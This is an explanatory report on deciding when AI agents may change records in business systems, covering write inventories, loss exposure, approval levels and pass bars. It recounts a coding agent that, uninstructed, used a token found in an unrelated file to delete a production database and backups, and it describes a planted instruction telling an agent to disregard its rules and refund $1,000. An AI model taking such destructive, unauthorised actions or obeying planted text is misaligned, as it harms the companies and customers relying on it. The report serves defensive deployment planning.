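# Go/no-go criteria for giving AI agents write access to business systems

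## What a go/no-go decision on write access is

A go/no-go decision is a yes or no that people give just before a risky step, after checking the situation against conditions they wrote down earlier. The step goes ahead if all the conditions hold and waits if any of them fails. Companies now face this decision with AI agents, which can look up a customer's order and, with the right permission, refund, cancel or delete it. Write access is permission to change the state of a system, whether by creating, altering, sending, paying or deleting something. A company can grant it in minutes, often because of a good demonstration, which is weak evidence that the agent should have it.

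### Agents, tools and writes

There is no consensus on what an AI agent is. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the common features as some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a user's goal. In this report, an agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over several steps. According to OpenAI's beginners' course *Building agents*, a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, but it becomes one when it is connected to other systems so that it acts on the user's behalf.

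A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name and a description of its inputs, and the model can find and call tools without a person choosing them. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software that runs the model sends it the customer's message, the company's instructions and the list of tools. The model replies with a short structured text that names the order-lookup tool and gives the order number. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then name the refund tool and an amount, and the software sends that request to the payment system. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes agent software that repeats this loop until the model replies without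 calling a tool, or calls a tool reserved for the final output.

The model only produces text. Whether money moves depends on which tools the software offers and what permissions those tools have, and the company controls both. IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its action-space, and treats this separately from autonomy, the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal. An agent with a payment tool has a large action-space even if a person must approve every payment. Removing that approval raises the risk even though the tools stay the same.

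A read retrieves information from a system, while a write changes what the system holds. An agent with read access can still leak customer data, but a person usually sees its wrong answers before they do any damage and can check or ignore them. A wrong write may take effect without anyone checking it. It stays in the records, and other systems and employees act on it. For example, the warehouse ships to the wrong address, the accounts close with a mistaken refund in them, or an employee treats an order as cancelled because the file says so. Writes also vary in how easy they are to undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule after an error, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation.

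From here on, a "wrong write" means a change that falls outside the request, violates policy or exceeds the agent's authority. Examples are refunding the wrong order, refunding an item returned after the deadline, and paying $250 when the agent's limit is $200. The customer will probably complain about the first but not the other two, so customer satisfaction is a poor way to detect wrong writes.

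Toolmakers can label their tools to help with this. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog describes labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, and whether repeating a call has any further effect. The cautious default is to treat an unlabeled tool as one that writes, may destroy something, and may have further effects each time a call is repeated. But every label is only a hint, so the company still has to find out what each tool does.

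### A refund agent at an invented retailer

This example uses an invented online retailer and invented figures. The retailer's customer-service agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and can issue refunds of up to $200, cancel orders and change delivery addresses. A wrong refund costs the retailer $75 on average, so if 1% of requests ended in a wrong refund, it would lose $750 a day. The cost of a wrong address is harder to estimate. The retailer might have to pay for a second delivery, or a stranger might receive a parcel with someone else's name and phone number on it.

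Four people have a say in what the agent may do. The business owner runs customer service, knows the refund policy and is accountable for the money. The engineer built the agent and its tools. The security reviewer looks for ways to make the agent misbehave, as a dishonest customer or an outside attacker would. The operator watches the agent in production and can switch it off. Their interests differ somewhat. The owner wants shorter queues before the holidays and the engineer wants to see the agent running, but the operator gets called at night if something goes wrong.

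These four are really deciding about each permission separately, since the agent may turn out to be fit to issue small refunds but not to change an address. For each permission, they need to know the exposure, meaning the most damage the permitted writes could do before someone notices and stops them. The $200 limit caps each refund, but not the total if a fault repeats in every conversation from midnight until the operator wakes up.

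### Staging, pass bars and the go/no-go table

Production means the live systems that customers and staff depend on. Staging is a copy of those systems where the company tests the agent without live data or live effects, so a refund issued in staging moves no money. IMDA advises companies to test in an environment that mirrors production as closely as possible, but to weigh that realism against the danger of giving an agent early access to tools that affect the real world. Because staging never matches production exactly, companies can narrow the gap with shadow mode, where the agent runs on live requests but the software records its writes instead of carrying them out.

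Before any testing, the four people agree on acceptance criteria, the written conditions that the agent must meet. They split its performance into dimensions, which are properties measured separately, such as task success or resistance to planted instructions. They give each dimension a pass bar, the value it must reach. They have to set the bars first because people who have already seen a score of 94 percent can easily persuade themselves that 94 is enough.

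Some failures are ship blockers, meaning they stop the release whatever the agent's other scores are. For example, if the agent pays a refund because a message told it to ignore the policy, handling the other 999 conversations that day correctly does not make up for it.

The go/no-go table is the signed record that lists each bar with its result, its evidence and the decision. For the retailer, one bar might be that the agent never pays a refund in response to an instruction hidden in an order note. If the agent pays one such refund in a test, the row lists that refund as the result, the log of the test run as the evidence, and no-go as the decision. If the signatories accept a result that missed its bar, they sign a waiver that expires on a stated date.

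Test scores fill only part of such a table. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) distinguishes capability, what an agent can do under test, from readiness, whether a company can deploy it safely, lawfully and accountably for a defined purpose. An agent may handle refunds very well and still have no owner, no monitoring and no way to roll back its changes. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai and has an interest in the readiness score the paper promotes, which runs in software with the same name as the company, but the distinction is valid without the score.

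A clean run is a test run in which the failure that the testers are counting did not occur. A long string of clean runs might come from a safe agent or from a test that cannot detect the failure. Testers can distinguish the two with a seeded fault, a defect they deliberately put into the agent or its environment to check that the test detects it.

### Where the practice comes from

The most familiar model is the launch poll in spaceflight. NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), a policy directive revalidated in April 2025, covers missions for which NASA buys or manages the launch. It sets out a review of the rocket 30 to 60 days before launch, a flight readiness review 12 to 3 days before, and a launch readiness review no later than the day before. At the end of the last review, the responsible managers sign a certificate of flight readiness. The poll takes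 place about five minutes before launch, and every party polled must answer "Go" before the final count can start. Once the count has started, nobody may waive a mandatory launch constraint. The rocket's maker also polls its own people. Griffin (2022), in *ULA Launch Conductor Polling for “Go” for Launch*, reported the United Launch Alliance conductor doing so for an Atlas V.

People remember the poll, but it takes minutes and depends on weeks of review. By then the parties have closed most of the open questions and signed off on the answers. The signatures record who agreed to what, but they do not make a launch safe, as the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger showed.

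The idea of acceptance comes from contracts. Under *Subpart 46.5* of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, acceptance is the acknowledgment that goods or services conform to the contract's requirements for quality and quantity. The government ordinarily finishes its quality checks before accepting anything and records acceptance in a signed certificate. The buyer therefore compares the goods with a description that both sides agreed on before delivery, rather than judging whether they are good in general. Acceptance criteria for an agent work in the same way.

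The production readiness review is software's version of a go/no-go decision. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its large services running, carry out this review before they take responsibility for a service. *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* explains that they work through a checklist specific to the service. For example, they check whether an update affects too large a share of the system at once, and whether they have monitoring and alerts for every failure that users can see. Google's engineers also use a "dark launch", in which they send part of the live traffic to both the old and new services and discard the new service's responses. Shadow mode applies the same idea to an agent's writes.

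The strictest of these reviews may be the Fedora Project's, in which volunteers take part. The project publishes a free Linux operating system, and before each public release it holds a meeting at which representatives of development, quality assurance and release engineering must agree unanimously. Fedora's *Release validation test plan* calls a failure to meet a release criterion a "release blocker bug". If an accepted blocker is still unaddressed or the validation tests are incomplete, quality assurance must withhold approval, and the release slips by a week.

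### What is different about an agent

Engineers who inspect an operating system or a rocket can generally expect it to be the same the next day. Fedora relies on this. Once the meeting has approved a release, no later test result reverses the decision. Because of how agents work, a company would be making a mistake if it treated one this way.

The first is that the same input can lead to different actions. A language model usually draws each piece of its output at random from a set of likely ones, so an identical refund request can end in a payment on one run and a question to the customer on the next. IMDA calls agent behaviour "inherently stochastic" and advises companies to run the same tests several times, and over varied data, to catch rare but serious behaviour. The retailer needs to know how reliably the agent does the task, and one successful run shows only that it can. A common measure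 of this reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent runs.

Evidence about an agent also goes out of date when someone changes the agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim must rest on results for the exact configuration the company deploys, and that a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow calls for a retest of whatever it affects. IMDA is a little more relaxed and says that a refinement of the prompt may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one. Lighter reviews save effort, but a short edit can have a large effect. If the engineer adds the words "be generous with loyal customers" to the retailer's prompt, the refund policy changes.

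An agent also poses a risk that a rocket launch does not, because the text it reads can change what it does. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, and an attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines as untrusted text that tries to override the agent's instructions. OpenAI's practical guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. At the invented retailer, that message would fail if the refund tool itself refused any amount above $200, because ordinary software would enforce the limit regardless of the message's wording. A limit stated only in the prompt gives much less protection. The same message asking for $190 would be within either limit, so the retailer would have to rely on the agent's resistance to planted instructions, which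 it can only establish by testing.

An approval for an agent therefore has to name the configuration it covers, and someone must be able to withdraw it. It is harder to settle how much evidence the approval should rest on. OpenAI recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments. The refund agent does at least two of these. The oversight should continue "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This is sensible advice, but the retailer's four people still have to decide how much confidence is enough to let the agent pay $200 unsupervised, whether the same amount would do for changing an address, and what should count as grounds for that confidence. In general, deciding what evidence justifies which write permission has to start with a list of the writes, before anyone sets a threshold,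 runs a test or signs a table.

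## Listing the writes an agent can make and the damage each could do

The retailer's four people need an inventory with one row for each change the agent could make. If they approved just "the refund agent", they might not know whether it can refund the same order twice, or whether its account can also delete customers. Each row names the action, the system it changes, the credential (a password, key or token that authorizes requests), the records the agent can reach, whether anyone can undo the action and for how long, and who would notice an error.

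The engineer can copy most of the actions and systems from the agent's list of tools. The other columns take some asking around. Each system's administrator knows what a credential permits, the supplier knows how long customers have to undo a deletion, and customer-service staff know which mistakes people complain about. The retailer's inventory might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Action | System | Credential | Records within reach | Undo | Who would notice an error |
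|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund of up to $200 | Payments | The agent's own key, with the limit built in | Any order paid for in the past year | None; the retailer can only ask for the money back | Finance, the next morning |
| Cancel an order | Orders | An account shared with customer-service staff | Any unshipped order | About four hours, until the warehouse releases the stock | The customer, when no parcel comes |
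| Change a delivery address | Orders | The same staff account | Any unshipped order | Until the parcel leaves that evening | The customer, days later |
| Send a reply | Email | The agent's own mailbox | Any email address | None | The recipient |
| Delete a customer record | Orders | The same staff account | All 400,000 customers | 30 days, from nightly backups | Perhaps nobody, until the customer logs in |

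The last two rows are easy to forget. A reply to a customer is also a write, and the agent could promise money in one. The inventory should include deleting a customer record because the staff account permits it, even though the agent has no tool for it.

An undo only helps if someone notices the error in time. The retailer can correct an address until the evening, but the customer may take three days to realise that the parcel went elsewhere, so in practice a wrong address is irreversible. IMDA also warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a sale. If the warehouse has sold the last kettle to someone else, restoring the cancelled order in the database does not put the kettle back in stock.

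### What the prompt allows and what the credential allows

The credential determines which of a tool's requests the receiving system will accept, and it often permits far more than the prompt does. The retailer's prompt covers refunds, cancellations and address changes, but the staff account used for two of those can also delete customer records. A bug in a tool, or a new tool added later, could let the agent delete them.

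Some agents have tools so general that their credentials are almost the only limit on what they can write. IMDA gives the example of an agent that operates a computer and browser, and can therefore do anything a person could do with them. Similarly, a coding agent on a developer's machine may have a single tool, "run a command", which covers every write that any credential on that machine permits. The inventory for such an agent has to start from the credentials it could find, including those nobody meant to give it.

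PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had no such inventory of its tokens when it lost its production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X about 30 hours after the deletion. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, the agent came across a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.

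To do this, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. The founder had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used it in a single request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, though the wording it later quoted covered only git, a program for tracking changes to code. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This widely discussed "confession" is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent wrote it after the event and, as IMDA notes, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The token is better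 evidence, because Railway confirms that its system accepted the request as it would have accepted one from any other program.

Press accounts differ on where the agent was working. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that PocketOS meant it to work only in a test environment, while TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the company was using it on live infrastructure. Both are partly right, since the task was in staging but the token worked in production. An inventory based on the task would have listed some changes to staging, whereas one based on the credentials within the agent's reach would have shown that it could delete any volume in the account.

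The two companies also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or one environment within it, but that this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Railway should know its own product, so Crane was probably wrong about environments. His complaint about operations is stronger, because the post describes these tokens by how much of the account they cover. A token for changing production domains could presumably still have deleted a production volume. Railway does offer finer permissions through a login system for third-party apps.

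IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in the prompt. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and only the minimum access that its task requires. Permissions should generally expire after a set time or session. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That last rule would not have helped PocketOS, because its founder was entitled to delete his own database, but minimum access would have. The retailer can apply minimum access by replacing the shared staff account with one that can only cancel orders and change addresses, which removes the last row from its inventory.

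Newer models still need these limits. PocketOS was using what its founder called Anthropic's flagship model. Three months later, the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Whether anyone can undo the write

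When the PocketOS founder published his post, he did not know whether Railway could recover the data. His company had restored a three-month-old backup, and he had spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his message and says the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

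Other accounts describe a lasting loss. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". Both match the founder's first post and may simply be based on it. His confirmation of the recovery is stronger evidence than Railway's because he would have had good reason to complain if it had failed. However, he did not say in his message whether every record was restored.

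The deletion was immediate because the agent made it through Railway's API, the interface for software. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API could not be undone. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. The undo column for this action therefore had two correct answers, 48 hours for the dashboard and none for the API.

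According to Abdelwahab, Railway has since made every deletion a "soft delete", whether a person or a program requests it. Railway schedules the deletion, and the customer has 48 hours to reverse it. Railway also delays deleting the backups. It keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as hardware failure, even for customers who never set up backups.

These protections do not cover every kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on the forum, a customer had deleted a schema (a group of tables inside a database) and asked for the same rescue that PocketOS got. The reply was that the two cases were very different. PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway has safeguards for, while this customer's volume still existed but held less data.

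The retailer should therefore record only the undo that its supplier promises for that action and route, and test it in staging. It should also compare the promised window with its own working hours. PocketOS's founder contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but if an agent deletes a less important database at four on a Friday afternoon and nobody looks at it until Monday, a 48-hour window will already have closed.

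### Calculating the exposure

For payments, the exposure is the number of writes per day, multiplied by the largest amount per write and by the number of days before someone stops the agent. Finance notices the refund agent's errors the next morning, so call the delay one day:

1,000 × $200 × 1 = $200,000

The $200,000 is a worst case in which every request ends in a wrong refund of the maximum amount, and it can be calculated from the permissions and the delay alone. The retailer also needs its expected loss, such as the $750 a day at a 1% error rate, but that depends on an error rate it hasn't measured yet.

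That is useful because nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents cause serious damage. Aaron Rose of Check Point, which sells security products, suggested to ITPro that "many more incidents" were quietly happening at other companies. He may be right, but this is his impression, and the article gives no count to support it.

The retailer can reduce the exposure in several ways:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Exposure |
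|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 1,000 × $200 × 1 day | $200,000 |
| Limit of $50 per refund | 1,000 × $50 × 1 day | $50,000 |
| Cap of $60,000 a day on all refunds | $60,000 × 1 day | $60,000 |
| Someone stops the agent within an hour | 1,000 ÷ 24 × $200 | about $8,300 |
| Limit of $50, and someone stops the agent within an hour | 1,000 ÷ 24 × $50 | about $2,100 |

The one-hour figures assume that requests arrive evenly through the day. Stopping the agent faster helps most here, but the hour has to include waking the operator at night. A lower limit is easier to enforce, but staff must then handle every larger refund. The cap must exceed the total on a busy day, or customers with valid claims will have to wait. It also resets each morning, so a fault that runs unnoticed for three days could cost $180,000. The retailer can prevent this by having the payment system alert the operator and block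 further refunds until someone has investigated the cause.

None of this catches small errors well. If the agent refunds $3,000 a day for items returned too late, the total may stay below the cap, and the customers who receive the money have no reason to complain. After 30 days, the retailer has lost $90,000. Someone has to check a sample of ordinary refunds to find a fault like this.

The calculation also assumes one refund per request. But 1,000 is the number of requests customers usually make, and software may not enforce it as a limit. If the payment system accepted one $200 refund per second, a faulty agent could send 86,400 in a day, worth $17.28 million, provided there were enough orders and money. The retailer can rely on the $200,000 figure only if the refund tool blocks a second payment on the same request and the agent cannot invent requests. IMDA suggests rate limits to prevent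 excessive use of tools, and one on the refund tool would also help.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, puts a cap of this kind into its payroll agent's credential. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the human resources director issues a new authorisation before each monthly payroll. The authorisation lists the records the agent may use and limits the bank transfer to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. If the agent miscalculates a salary, the company can still lose money, but only up to the transfer limit.

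Some exposures are easier to count in units other than dollars. If 3,000 orders are waiting to ship and the agent's account can change any of them, a fault could send 3,000 parcels to the wrong addresses. If the address tool accepts only orders from the customer in the current conversation, one bad conversation can affect only that customer's parcels.

### Choosing a level of access for each action

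With the inventory and the exposures in front of them, the four people can choose how much freedom the agent should have. For refunds, the choices are:

- Read only: the agent looks up the order and tells a member of staff what it found.
- Draft for a person to carry out: the agent writes out a proposed refund, and a person enters it in the payment system.
- Write after approval: the agent prepares the refund, and the software sends it once a person agrees.
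- Write alone within limits: the agent issues the refund, and the payment system refuses anything above the limit or the cap.
- Write alone without limits: the agent issues whatever refund it considers right.

IMDA has a similar scale with four degrees of human involvement, from a person who reviews and approves every action to one who only observes. The scale does not separate drafting from writing after approval, but the difference matters for security. An agent that only drafts needs no write credential, while one that writes after approval works through software that holds one, so the reliability of the approval step depends on the mechanism that enforces it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the system rather than the prompt where possible.

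Approval also takes up a lot of staff time. Reviewing 1,000 refunds a day at one minute each takes almost 17 hours, and reviewers may start clicking "approve" without reading. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take to respond. If they almost never reject anything, they may not be checking properly. The software should also refuse the action by default when no reviewer is available.

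The retailer therefore has good reason to decide on each action separately and save approval for the writes that need it. If it chose one level of approval for the whole agent, it would either have staff approve harmless changes or let the agent make dangerous ones alone. Dayos, a business automation company, avoided this when it gave an agent its internal IT requests. According to IMDA, it scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests make up 60% of the total, and the agent handles these without an engineer, while a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The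 case study reports savings on licences but no error rates, so it shows that a company can work this way but not how well the agent performs.

An action also has to be defined narrowly enough that the person approving it knows what they are allowing. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, requests approval before it edits files, and the approval lasts only until the session ends. A user can permanently approve a type of command, but the software can prompt them again if the agent later adds something suspicious to it. "Issue a refund" is similarly broad because it covers refunds of any size. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes an arrangement in which people approve only payments above a set amount.

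The retailer could split refunds in the same way, with the agent issuing those up to $50 alone, within a daily cap, and those from $50 to $200 after approval. It might also require approval for cancellations, and have the agent only draft address changes until someone finds a way to catch errors before parcels leave. These are proposals to test, and any later move to a higher level would need its own decision. Letting the agent write alone without limits is hard to justify for any kind of payment, because the retailer would not know how much it could lose.

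## Choosing the dimensions and setting a pass bar for each

Suppose two agents each handle 990 of the retailer's 1,000 daily requests correctly. The first passes the remaining ten to staff, while the second pays a wrong refund on all ten. Both have a success rate of 99%, but the second loses $750 a day. A single score doesn't show this difference, so the retailer needs a separate bar for each dimension.

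### What to measure

Ten dimensions cover most of what matters for an agent with write access:

| Dimension | How the testers measure it |
|---|---|
| Task success | Compare the records after each conversation with the records the policy calls for |
| Wrong writes | Count every unwarranted change, even if the customer also got what they asked for |
| Consistency | Run each task several times and calculate pass^k |
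| Robustness | Reword the requests, rearrange the data and make tools fail, then see how far success drops |
| Handing over when unsure | Include requests that only a person should decide, and count how many reach a person |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Hide instructions in order notes and messages, and count the writes that follow them |
| Recovery | Cause a fault, then time how long people take to notice it, stop the agent and restore the records |
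| Completeness of logs | Pick writes at random and try to reconstruct each one from the log |
| Latency | Find the time within which 95% of replies arrive |
| Cost | Add up the model charges, tool charges and staff time for each request |

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a shorter list of four dimensions, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. They deliberately leave out attacks, so a company that used only their list would not test for planted instructions.

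Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the agent's decisions). Both depend on good logs. Pan and colleagues want the log to link each task to the configuration that ran, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions the software checked, any human intervention and the effects on other systems. If the retailer's log records only "refund issued, $40", finance can see that money left but can't tell whether a customer, a bug or a planted instruction caused it.

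Testers need to check how the agent reached a result as well as the result itself. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so nothing goes wrong, but someone who guessed a reference could change a stranger's flight the same way.

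Measuring several dimensions also exposes agents that score well on one by failing on another. An agent that refuses every refund makes no wrong refunds, and one that hands every request to staff never misses a case that needs them. The retailer would detect both problems from low task success scores.

### How reliable agents have been in tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The 165 questions they took from GAIA call for web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings, so it is closer to the retailer's case. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

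The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the requests, gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose a lot over 24 months of model releases, but reliability rose only a little. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out of the score because averaging can hide rare but severe failures.

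The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the outcome was the same every time. This is why the least accurate agent on the tracker has a consistency score of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy. The retailer should instead use pass^k, which is high only when an agent succeeds consistently.

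A pass bar also has to specify the formula behind the score, as the history of this one shows. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an early draft of the study, reported consistency scores from 30% to 75%. Readers then found that the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. If the retailer had set a bar of 0.8 under the old formula, no agent would have passed, and some would have passed after the correction without behaving any differently.

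Most agents coped well with tool faults and rearranged data, but some did much worse when the request was reworded. The lowest robustness score for rewording was 0.76, meaning the agent kept about three-quarters of its normal success rate. Robustness to rewording matters a great deal for refunds because customers phrase the same complaint in many different ways.

The results on confidence are worse, since all the agents were overconfident on τ-bench, and for most of them a low confidence score was no better than chance at picking out failures. The retailer would therefore do better to base the handover on facts that ordinary software can check, such as the amount, the age of the order or an earlier refund on it, than to rely on a rule such as "hand over when confidence is below 80%".

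Even the most compliant agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 1% of tasks. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. These figures come from only 26 customer-service tasks, with one software setup for each benchmark and a model acting as judge, so they are a poor guide to how any particular agent will perform. Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to build their own tests, but the results suggest what the retailer should check most carefully.

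### Four ways to derive a bar

The easiest pass bar to defend is the error rate of the people who do the work now. The retailer could draw 1,000 past refunds at random and have two reviewers check each one independently, since they may disagree about what the policy means. Suppose they find eight wrong refunds, or 0.8%. At $75 per wrong refund and 1,000 requests a day, staff errors cost $600 a day. The owner would need a good reason to accept an agent that does worse.

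Matching staff performance may not be enough, however. Staff errors tend to be scattered, because different people misread different cases. A fault in an agent can repeat in every similar conversation, and customers may tell each other how to exploit it.

The second method starts from a loss that the owner is willing to accept:

tolerated error rate = tolerated daily loss ÷ (requests per day × average cost per error)

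If the owner accepts a loss of $150 a day from wrong refunds, this gives:

$150 ÷ (1,000 × $75) = 0.002, or 0.2%

The agent may then make two wrong refunds a day on average. The bar has to change when the number of requests or the average cost per error changes. If requests double to 2,000 a day before the holidays, the same $150 allows an error rate of only 0.1%. If the agent handles only refunds of up to $50, with 600 requests a day and an average cost of $30 per error, the bar rises to about 0.8%. A lower refund limit therefore reduces the exposure and makes the bar easier to meet.

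An average like this doesn't protect the retailer from one terrible day, so the refund limit and the daily cap are still needed. It also leaves out harms that are hard to price. For example, the damage from sending a parcel to a violent former partner far exceeds the cost of a second delivery.

The first two methods can give different results. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would lose $375 a day, which is $225 less than the staff lose now, yet it would fail the 0.2% bar. The owner might reasonably keep the bar because a repeated fault is more dangerous than scattered mistakes, but should know how much the delay costs. If the agent passes every other bar by a wide margin, the owner might decide that the $150 limit was too strict and set a new one for the next test.

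The retailer's 0.2% bar applies only to wrong refunds, so it is less demanding than it sounds for agents that fail a fifth of their benchmark tasks. An agent could resolve 85% of requests, hand 14.8% to staff and still meet it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its unpredictability stops mattering, and they doubt that current agents are on course for that.

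A pass bar can also come from a legal or contractual duty. American aviation rules set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a contract required the retailer to complete 99% of refunds within five working days, that would be the bar for speed.

Many duties apply to every case. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. The airline owed the money for one wrong answer, however many correct ones the chatbot had given. A company can still use a target error rate to plan for such errors, but meeting the target won't be a defence.

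The last method is to compare the agent with its earlier versions. If they resolved 92% of requests and a new version resolves 84%, the new version probably has a fault. This comparison is a good way to notice a decline, but it can't show that the earlier level was acceptable, because the agent may have been making too many wrong refunds from the start.

If two methods give different numbers for the same dimension, the retailer should normally take the stricter one. Its bars might look like this, with every figure invented:

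| Dimension | Bar | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 85% of requests resolved without staff | Staff have time for 150 requests a day |
| Wrong writes | Wrong refunds on at most 0.2% of requests | Tolerated loss of $150 a day |
| Consistency | At least 80% of tasks succeed in all five runs | Judgement |
| Robustness | Success drops by at most 3 points, and wrong refunds stay within 0.2% | Judgement and tolerated loss |
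| Handing over when unsure | At least 98% of the requests reserved for staff | Judgement |
| Resistance to planted instructions | No write follows one | An attacker can repeat whatever works |
| Recovery | The operator stops the agent within an hour | Exposure of about $8,300 |
| Completeness of logs | Testers can reconstruct every write they pick | Duty to account for payments |
| Latency | 95% of replies within 20 seconds | Past chats, in which customers left after longer waits |
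| Cost | At most $1 per request | Half the present cost |

Working out how many runs it takes to show that the agent meets a bar as low as 0.2% is a separate, difficult problem.

### A published gate with five bars

Companies rarely publish their bars, which makes one small case study valuable. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate for an assistant that answers questions about marketing data. The assistant was still in development and had only internal users. Each time the engineers merged a change, software put a bank of test questions to the new build, or version, and compared the results with five bars:

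| Dimension | Bar | Reason for the bar | Results over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | Blocks badly broken builds while features are still changing | 91.5% to 100% |
| Keeping the context of a research conversation | At least 90% | Users notice lost context and struggle to recover it | 100% every time |
| Latency (95th percentile) | Under 15 seconds | Internal users gave up on slower replies | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
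| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Leaves room for borderline questions | 96% to 100% |
| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | Users expect a source for four in five claims that need one | 50% to 100% |

Evidence coverage is the percentage of answers that cite a source, counting only answers that require outside information. The gate promotes a build that meets all five bars. It rolls back a build if any result falls below 70% of its bar. For evidence coverage, which has a bar of 80%, that means any result below 56%. The gate holds all other builds for the engineers to examine.

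Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. The two rolled-back builds came from the first two runs and completed all their tasks, but each had evidence coverage of only 50%. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some of the bars removed. The gate would have promoted both builds without the evidence coverage bar, but removing the safety bar would not have changed any decisions.

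This is a good argument for separate dimensions, since a team that looked only at task success would have seen two perfect builds. It is weaker evidence that the gate protects users. A build counts as a severe failure in the ablation because the full gate rejected it, so the ablation can only show which bar caused the rejection, and the cause was the same for both builds.

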